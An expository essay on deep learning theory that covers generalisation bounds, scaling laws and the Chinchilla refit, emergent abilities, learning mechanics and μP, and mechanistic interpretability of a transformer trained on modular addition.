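Barak thinks deep learning differs from statistics for reasons largely unrelated to these puzzles. In the Windows on Theory essay on deep learning and statistics, he notes that the largest language models are not over-parameterised, because their datasets are even larger. He thinks networks are special because they are big in absolute terms. He accepts that training uses the same mathematics and code as fitting a statistical model, but argues that it is more like teaching mathematics to a student.

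Comparing a network to a statistical model leads to different expectations from comparing it to a student. In classical statistics, mixing data from two sources makes learning harder, whereas practising algebra does not hold back a student who is also learning calculus. Networks tend to improve with more varied data. Statistical estimates improve more and more slowly, and halving the error often takes four times the data, but a student may suddenly grasp an idea. Barak cites abrupt gains by Google's PaLM language model as it grew, but cautions that the plots cover only three sizes. A student also acquires a skill that is useful for other problems. Similarly, a network trained without labels to fill in missing parts of images forms internal representations that a very simple classifier can use to recognise objects.

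His best evidence comes from an experiment with colleagues on what networks learn internally. They attached the later layers of a network trained with labels to the early layers of one trained without them. The combined network lost little accuracy, so the two kinds of training had produced similar representations. One would not expect this if each network had merely fitted its own loss.

Solving the random-label puzzle would not refute Barak's argument, which makes it the most robust case for the separate-category view in this debate. But it is only an analogy, and it yields no predictions that a statistician could check, because Barak does not define "skill" and nobody can calculate a student's progress. He himself calls the metaphor "hardly perfect". He is also criticising statistics as the textbooks present it, and he compares statisticians who now study deep learning to the physicists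 who had to extend classical physics, which leaves room for the young-science view.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson takes up the puzzles that Barak sets aside, and shows that they also arise in models nobody finds mysterious. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, which can pass through almost any set of points. He trains it to reduce

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

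where wⱼ is the weight on the j-th power, so higher powers cost more. If the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial settles on that line, although countless wilder curves fit equally well. If the points are pure noise, it bends until it fits them. So the same model can memorise noise and still generalise from data that have a pattern.

Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the rest. He also uses a Gaussian process, an established statistical method, to repeat a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which some of the labels are wrong. The Gaussian process fits all the labels and still generalises reasonably well, but its generalisation gets steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rises, as it did for the networks.

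This shows that memorising noise isn't peculiar to deep learning. But Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simplicity into its loss, and nobody did that for the networks in the random-label experiment. To show that trained networks are simple in some comparable sense, he looks at how far they can be compressed.

### The compression bound

Suppose that, before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that describes every possible model in bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If a model with a b-bit description receives a share of 2^(−b), the shares of all the models add up to at most 1. This is a standard fact about such codes. Now accept a total chance δ of being misled, and allot each model its share of that chance, δ × 2^(−b). The polling formula limits the chance that any one model's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε to e^(−2nε²). Setting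 this equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here "test error" means the true error, on new data from the same source.

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write down. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 14.9, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. But if the code can describe the same network in 5,000 bits, the square root is about 0.19, so a network with no training errors would get at most 19% of new images wrong, with 95% confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it has a short description.

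The code has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise someone could train a network, assign it a one-bit name and claim a nearly perfect guarantee.

A network that fits random labels cannot have a short description. The chance that a given model matches 50,000 random labels from ten classes is 10^(−50,000). At most 2^5,000 models, or about 10^1,505, have descriptions of 5,000 bits or fewer, so the chance that even one of them fits is less than 10^(−48,000). The labels can be recovered from the network and the images, so the network's description must be about as long as a record of the labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. For a description that long, the square root in the bound exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is the right result for a network that can only guess the labels of new images. The bound therefore distinguishes the two runs of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which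 measures of capacity cannot do.

### How good the bounds are in practice

The 5,000-bit figure is only an illustration, and bounds for real networks have been much looser. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to show that a network's error on ImageNet was at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) made their networks easier to compress by restricting training to a limited set of combinations of the weights and rounding the results. For CIFAR-10, they guaranteed an error of at most 58.2%.

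Wilson cites a stronger guarantee from the same work, 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues got it by using part of the training data to choose a starting point, which determined which models would get short descriptions. They found that just checking this starting point against the rest of the data gave a comparable guarantee, and concluded that bounds of this kind explain little. The 58.2% figure is therefore the better measure of how much compression explains.

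A test set gives a much better guarantee than a compression bound. If 10,000 test images played no part in choosing the network, the polling formula gives 95% confidence that its true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above its test error. This requires no understanding of the network. Compression bounds are useful mainly as evidence about why networks generalise.

That evidence has become stronger for language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that tighten as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter way to describe a large model, which is to record how to train a copy of it instead of recording its weights. The copy generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model selects the ones the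 copy should learn from. Only the selections need recording, and these take few bits where the two models already agree. The code takes about one bit per parameter for models with a well-chosen balance of size and data. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones have shorter codes. The guarantee applies to the copy, which closely follows the original but is not identical to it.

Wilson co-wrote all three later papers, so the evidence for his position comes largely from one circle of researchers. But anyone can check the mathematics, and the bounds tend to get tighter as models get larger, whereas one would expect looser bounds based on capacity.

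### What is still unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds explain less than they seem to. The classical theorem concerns a family of models and holds for any source of data. A compression bound is smaller for an individual model with a short description, but the length of that description depends on the code, and another code could make it long. The bounds come out small because networks that fit real photographs happen to have short descriptions in the codes researchers use. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is a substantive assumption about the data, and that calling such networks "simple" makes it look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

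The guarantee holds for any code fixed in advance, so this objection does not weaken it. But the objection is correct about the explanation. The bound shows that a compressible network with few training errors will generalise, but it does not explain why such networks exist for real tasks or why training finds them.

Wilson acknowledges part of the problem, calling it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. Other researchers found a clue when they drew random weights until a network had low loss, and got competitive results on new data. If good solutions far outnumber bad ones, gradient descent may not need a special tendency to find them. The question would then be why architectures contain so many good solutions. The answer may also vary with the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work that traces success on images to particular statistical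 regularities in photographs, and other work in which the usual bias toward simple functions suits images but not tables of data. Simon and colleagues' proposed learning mechanics would have to account for such differences.

Wilson's reply succeeds on the narrower question. A model that can memorise anything may still generalise, and mathematics that predates modern deep learning is enough to explain how. But the reply does little to counter Barak's broader view, because Wilson agrees with him about what sets networks apart. Unlike a polynomial, which uses fixed powers of x, a network learns its own features and, with them, its own measure of which inputs are alike. For instance, two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, yet a network trained to judge the angle will represent them similarly. Wilson adds that some other methods can learn such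 measures too, so he thinks networks differ from them only in degree, while Barak thinks they differ in kind.

All these bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is often false in practice. Barak lists this as a separate puzzle in his earlier Windows on Theory post. He describes a study in which researchers built a new image set to match ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. Existing networks did significantly worse on it, although those that scored higher on the old images generally scored higher on the new ones. A rule with a short description can still fail when the source changes, as "grass means cow" would in Nguyen's example.

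## Scaling laws: prediction without explanation

Test sets and compression bounds apply to already trained networks. The largest language models cost so much that developers can usually train each one only once, so they want to know beforehand how well a model will perform. Since 2020, they have been able to use formulas known as scaling laws to forecast one number, the final loss, from much smaller training runs. These forecasts are among the most successful predictions in deep learning, but researchers have not agreed on why the laws hold.

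### What a scaling law is

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For size, the usual form is a power law:

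L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and E, A and α are constants. E is a floor, the loss that remains however large the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 divides the loss above the floor by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The factor is the same from 10 million to 100 million parameters as from 10 billion to 100 billion, so the loss above the floor falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

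To fit such a law, researchers train many small models of different sizes and record their final losses. They then find the constants that bring the formula closest to these losses. To forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, they put its size into the fitted formula.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law with model size, dataset size and computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range, and larger models learned more from each example. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train a very large model on a modest amount of data and stop well before its loss levelled off. They recommended that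 a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers went on to train models such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and reached a different recommendation. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine budgets of computation and tried models of many sizes at each, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models were too limited and the largest were trained on too little text. The best size grew as the 0.49th power of computation, which means that parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate. The other two methods gave powers of 0.50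 and 0.46.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. A model partway through a long run has a higher loss than one whose run was planned to end at that point, so they underestimated how well models do with less data. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the Chinchilla study. Later work cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traced another part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

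Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. They calculated that, for the computation spent on Gopher, the best model would be about four times smaller and see about four times as much text. So they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Their third method had produced a formula for the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

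The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. For Chinchilla these are 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. For a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they are 0.052 and 0.251, so the predicted loss is about 1.99. The larger model's size lowers its loss by 0.03, but training on less text raises it by 0.09. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two runs use similar amounts of compute.

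Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Gopher's computation was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment, so the comparison tested an extrapolation. It does not show that 70 billion parameters was the best choice, because the formula gave an optimum of only 40 billion for that budget and the test did not include a model of that size.

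### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the points in a published graph. After setting aside five outliers, they obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit had two errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term about 13% too large for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them. They confirmed the second error, which also explains why they reported such small uncertainties. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that uncertainties that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

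The original formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the 20 they had used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula recommends about 20, which removes the contradiction. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for the larger model, a gap about half as large as the original formula predicted.

The floor also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues had said that this constant should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even with an ideal model. If stopping a fitting program early can shift the constant this much, it is not yet a reliable measurement of anything about language. The advice about model size held up better because two methods that did not use the formula also supported it.

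Later work has supported Chinchilla's advice but questioned its formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its main recommendation. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that how researchers fit the curves can significantly change their conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which in one comparison had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error on models larger than those used for the fit.

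*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. That ratio is not right for every purpose, though. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Abilities that the loss does not reveal

Users care about what a model can do, but they cannot tell from its loss whether it can add numbers or answer a legal question. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one "not present in smaller models but ... present in larger models". Typically, models up to a certain size did no better than chance on a task and larger ones did much better, so someone who had tested only the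 smaller models would not have seen the improvement coming.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness could come from the scoring. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If mistakes on different digits are independent, the models get the whole answer right 0.1%, 3% and 35% of the time. The score for whole answers is almost flat and then jumps, although the score for single digits rises steadily.

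This explains some jumps, but probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes how Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with metrics that could show gradual progress. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't.

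If this always worked, anyone who could forecast the loss could also forecast abilities, at least for tasks whose thresholds were known. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities on data unlike their training data. The survey also considers it an open question whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows steady progress.

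Settling that question would not solve the forecasting problem. Developers can extrapolate from a finer score only if they have thought of the ability and built a test for it. They can find a threshold only by comparing models on both sides of it. A person who needs a correct ten-digit answer gets little from a model that usually gets nine digits right, so the score that jumps abruptly may be the one that matters for use. Scaling laws are good enough for deciding how to spend a training budget, but they do not provide the forecasts developers need to prepare safeguards for new abilities.

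### Kepler's laws without Newton's derivation

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found in measurements before anyone could explain them. Kepler's third law, from 1619, is also a power law. A planet's year, in Earth years, equals its distance from the Sun, as a multiple of Earth's, raised to the power 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the law gives it a year of 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler found the exponent by comparing observations. In 1687 Newton derived it from his law of gravity, which also explains how the constant in Kepler's law depends on the Sun's mass and why the planets depart slightly from the law.

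Scaling laws resemble Kepler's law before Newton, but they are less secure. Kepler's exponent of 1.5 fits every planet, whereas the data exponent for a single collection of models changed from 0.28 to 0.37 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it. Developers also need new constants for a different architecture or dataset. Nguyen observes that predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. Without a derivation, it is also hard to say when a trend will end.

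In another respect deep learning researchers are better off than Kepler, because they already know the equations that govern each step of training. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a response to Simon and colleagues from a researcher in the field, calls this the opposite of physics, where people usually found special cases before the general law. Deep learning has counterparts to both Newton's equations and Kepler's laws, but nobody can derive the latter from the former. Simon and colleagues say the obstacle is complexity. Billions of weights influence one another during training, and the structure of the data, which also affects the result, has no simple description.

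### Attempts to derive the exponents

Most theories trace the exponents to the data. If some facts and skills come up far more often than others, and a model learns the common ones first, each further improvement needs more data than the last. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turn an idea of this kind into a calculation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The avoidable uncertainty that remains after n earlier tokens falls as n^(−γ). They also measure the statistical connection between two tokens, which fades with the distance n between them as n^(−β).

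A model can use a connection only if it stands out from chance variation in the training text. With P tokens of text, this variation is about P^(−1/2), so the model can use connections up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the first formula gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)). For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times more text would let the model use connections over ten times the distance, which would halve the avoidable loss.

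The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), has no adjustable constants. It closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is a substantial advance, but it covers only the case where performance is limited by data, not by parameters or computation. It also assumes that the model quickly learns to use the connections within its reach, which may not hold for other architectures. And the value of γ comes from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of tokens directly is impossible.

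Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the data hardly affect the exponents. On their account, the loss falls as the one-third power of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The loss also falls in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth, for separate reasons. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, parameters grow as the cube of the width, so the loss also falls as the one-third power of the number of parameters. Different data would change only the coefficients, the A and B in formulas like Chinchilla's.

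Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are not far from one third, and Liu and Gore show that their own formula fits several families of models. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing. The hypothesis conflicts with Simon and colleagues' remark that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions. It also seems to conflict with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, in which texts with different statistics can produce different exponents. Liu and Gore and Cagnetta and colleagues could both be partly right, because the former consider models that see new text at every step, while the latter consider models with limited text. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

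### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues' case for the young-science view rests on five lines of research, which they think are merging into a theory of training.

One approach studies simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly. In a deep linear network, the only operations are multiplication and addition. The smallest has two weights and computes w₂ × w₁ × x. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, they barely change at first. As they grow, each speeds up the other, and the error drops quickly before levelling off. Larger versions go through a series of these drops, learning the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. *thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions the related idea that a large model's smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small jumps, one for each ability the model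 learns. This would explain how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls predictably, and a theory that could predict scaling exponents would help test it.

Researchers also study networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of particles and apply it to a real container. In the "lazy" limit, the weights hardly move and the network forms no new features, while in the "rich" limit it does form them. Simon and colleagues show both behaviors in one small network by changing only the number that multiplies its output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved, but with 0.1 the weights grew and lined up with the directions in the data that determined the answer.

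A third line of research concerns simple empirical laws, including scaling laws and the tendency of the loss landscape's sharpness to settle near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This tendency complicated the explanation of batch normalisation. The fourth concerns settings such as the learning rate, and the fifth concerns evidence that different networks end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

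These lines of research are not yet connected. The exact results are for networks much simpler than an LLM, and most of the regularities in large models have not been derived from theory. The work on training settings comes closest to a theory that changes how people train large models.

### Learning rates that transfer

Trying many learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, and the best rate for a small model is usually too high for a wider one. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and a training step raises every weight by 0.001. The sum rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step raises the sum by 10, which could make training fail. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

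Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how such adjustments should go throughout a network, in a scheme called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

The theory supplies the power c, which is −1 in the example above, and the developer finds η₀ by trial on a small model. Yang's analysis also shows that, as the width goes to infinity, every choice that lets a network learn without diverging either leaves its features fixed during training or lets them change. μP is the choice that lets them change. In tests on transformers, the best learning rate fell with width under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under μP.

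Here a theory predicts something useful about a large model before anyone trains it, but η₀ still has to come from experiment, and both models have to be wide enough. The mathematics describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, so it does not fully explain why the method works at practical widths. There is some evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as it widens and largely determine the best settings. Researchers have extended the approach to depth, which again has two possible limits, and it is unclear which matters more.

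*quick paper review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, accepts μP as the notable exception to the theory's lack of practical results. But its author argues that people could have found μP's rules by experiment or from simple toy models, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with LLMs. Those toy models are multi-layer linear networks, which are the first item in Simon and colleagues' own evidence. So the criticism is a stronger objection to elaborate mathematics than to theory in general.

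### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They do not expect learning mechanics to explain everything about a model, and this is their answer to the objection that a theory of weights and gradients is too far removed from the behaviour people care about.

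The reviewer on LessWrong replies that a theory of this scope would fall short of the paper's title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Even a complete learning mechanics would not identify the procedure a given network had learned, and an auditor could not use it to check the network. A reader commenting on the review asks whether there will ever be a theory of biology or a formal theory of psychology. Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to strict bounds on the worst case. Such predictions are useful for planning a training run, but they would not guarantee that a finished model will never do a particular thing.

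Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without success. They point out that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that there are now far more researchers and far more to measure, and that major sciences took several decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they are weaker evidence that a theory exists. Critics also say that the networks that theorists understand are primitive compared with an LLM. Simon and colleagues agree that reaching LLMs will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of separate parts are already useful. One of their examples is scaling laws, which developers do use, but a theory would still have to explain why those laws hold.

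Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. A commenter on the review holds a version of this view and takes theorists' difficulties with the latest LLMs as a sign that they are studying the wrong thing. The reviewer replies that the learning procedure must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The reviewer also asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Simon and colleagues want both theories. *thoughts on learning mechanics* is sympathetic to them but has not yet found a satisfying theory of data.

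The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think people and AI systems are more likely to find it together. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee one another.

Simon and colleagues also name ten problems that they expect learning mechanics to be able to solve within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws before training any models. *thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that this would be a demanding test because each exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. This forecast also gives the young-science view a claim that could fail, which the comparison with steam engines does not. If developers still have to measure the exponents in 2036, Simon and colleagues will have been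 wrong about at least this part of their theory.

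## A small network that adds numbers: what a full explanation looks like

Researchers have to analyze a trained network to find out what procedure it has learned. They have done this most thoroughly with a small transformer that adds whole numbers. It learned a method that anyone who knows school trigonometry can follow, although researchers still disagree about one step.

### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it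 on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. It had memorised the answers, much as Zhang and colleagues' image networks memorised random labels. But the researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this late jump, called grokking, in 2022, in small transformers trained on several similar tasks.

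The jump depended on regularisation, in this case weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It also depended on a shortage of data. When the researchers supplied enough training sums, the training and test losses fell together.

### Addition by rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number 100 is then at an angle of about 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. Since a full turn doesn't change the position, adding the angles gives the remainder after dividing the sum of the two numbers by 113.

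The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, which is how many places apart consecutive numbers lie on that circle. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the important frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation for each frequency has three steps, where w stands for 2πk/113.

1. The first weights convert the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
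2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, for instance cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the weights can store them.

The network then adds up the results for the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total:

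score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

For a = 100, b = 50 and the answer c = 37, a+b−c is 113. Each of the five terms is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, so the total is 5. For c = 38, the terms are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is about −2.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. Adding up all five frequencies widens the gap, giving 37 a total of 5 and 45 a total of about 1.4. The real network gives the five cosines somewhat different weights, but the right answer still scores highest.

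### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and internal values rose and fell in regular waves. Ten such waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, matched the last set of weights with an error of under 0.55%. The network produces 113 scores for each sum, or about 1.4 million in total, and a weighted version of the formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores.

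A formula can fit the outputs even if the network computes them in some other way, so the researchers also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten waves from reaching the last weights, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability, so the rest of the network was contributing nothing useful.

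Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study what happened during training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well they did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network just memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied more and more on the five frequencies, although its test loss barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which added noise that drowned out the general one.

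So a sudden gain in ability can come from a gradual change inside a network. This is relevant to the apparently sudden abilities of larger models, but researchers can't yet use it to forecast them. Researchers learned which five frequencies to track only by studying the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

The explanation also mainly covers the trained network rather than why training produces it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) described the latter as an open question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since developed a mathematical account of how the frequencies emerge, using simplified versions of the training process.

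### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network trained on this task learns the same method. They used addition modulo 59 and called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. Its second step multiplies values from the two inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that sets how much each input contributes. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, which cannot multiply this way but learned to add just as accurately.

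They concluded that the constant-attention networks use the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. The score for one frequency is

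|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor does not appear in the Clock formula, and it shrinks towards zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A Pizza network should therefore have trouble with such pairs, as Zhong and colleagues found when they restricted one to a single circle. It got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for pairs at certain distances. With three circles it got 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. For single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%.

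The method a network used varied with its width and the strength of its attention. Many networks used neither method. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into two methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the combination leaves only one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and their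 experiments support this.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. In both, the neurons in the middle layer received the sum of two points on a circle, as the Pizza method requires. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

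If the two 2025 papers are right, Nanda and colleagues' second step needs correcting, but the rest of the explanation would survive, including the circles, the important frequencies and the final sum of cosines. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found the circular arrangement. The second step also had the loosest fit. The products of cosines and sines accounted for more than 90% of the variation in what the last weights read from the middle layer, which is high but leaves room for a different formula. The two 2025 papers have the same two lead authors, so an independent check would be valuable.

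### Thousands of explanations for one network

Researchers can also disagree about a single network because several explanations pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

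The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps, even when the researchers altered the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations contradict one another.

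The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left the network with less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so reproducing its outputs is an easy test to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even simpler example to show how a harder test can help. Suppose a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if either neuron is removed, so each neuron on its own seems to explain the behaviour. The two explanations are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't help. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation that mentions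 only B cannot account for. The same test on B rules out the explanation that mentions only A.

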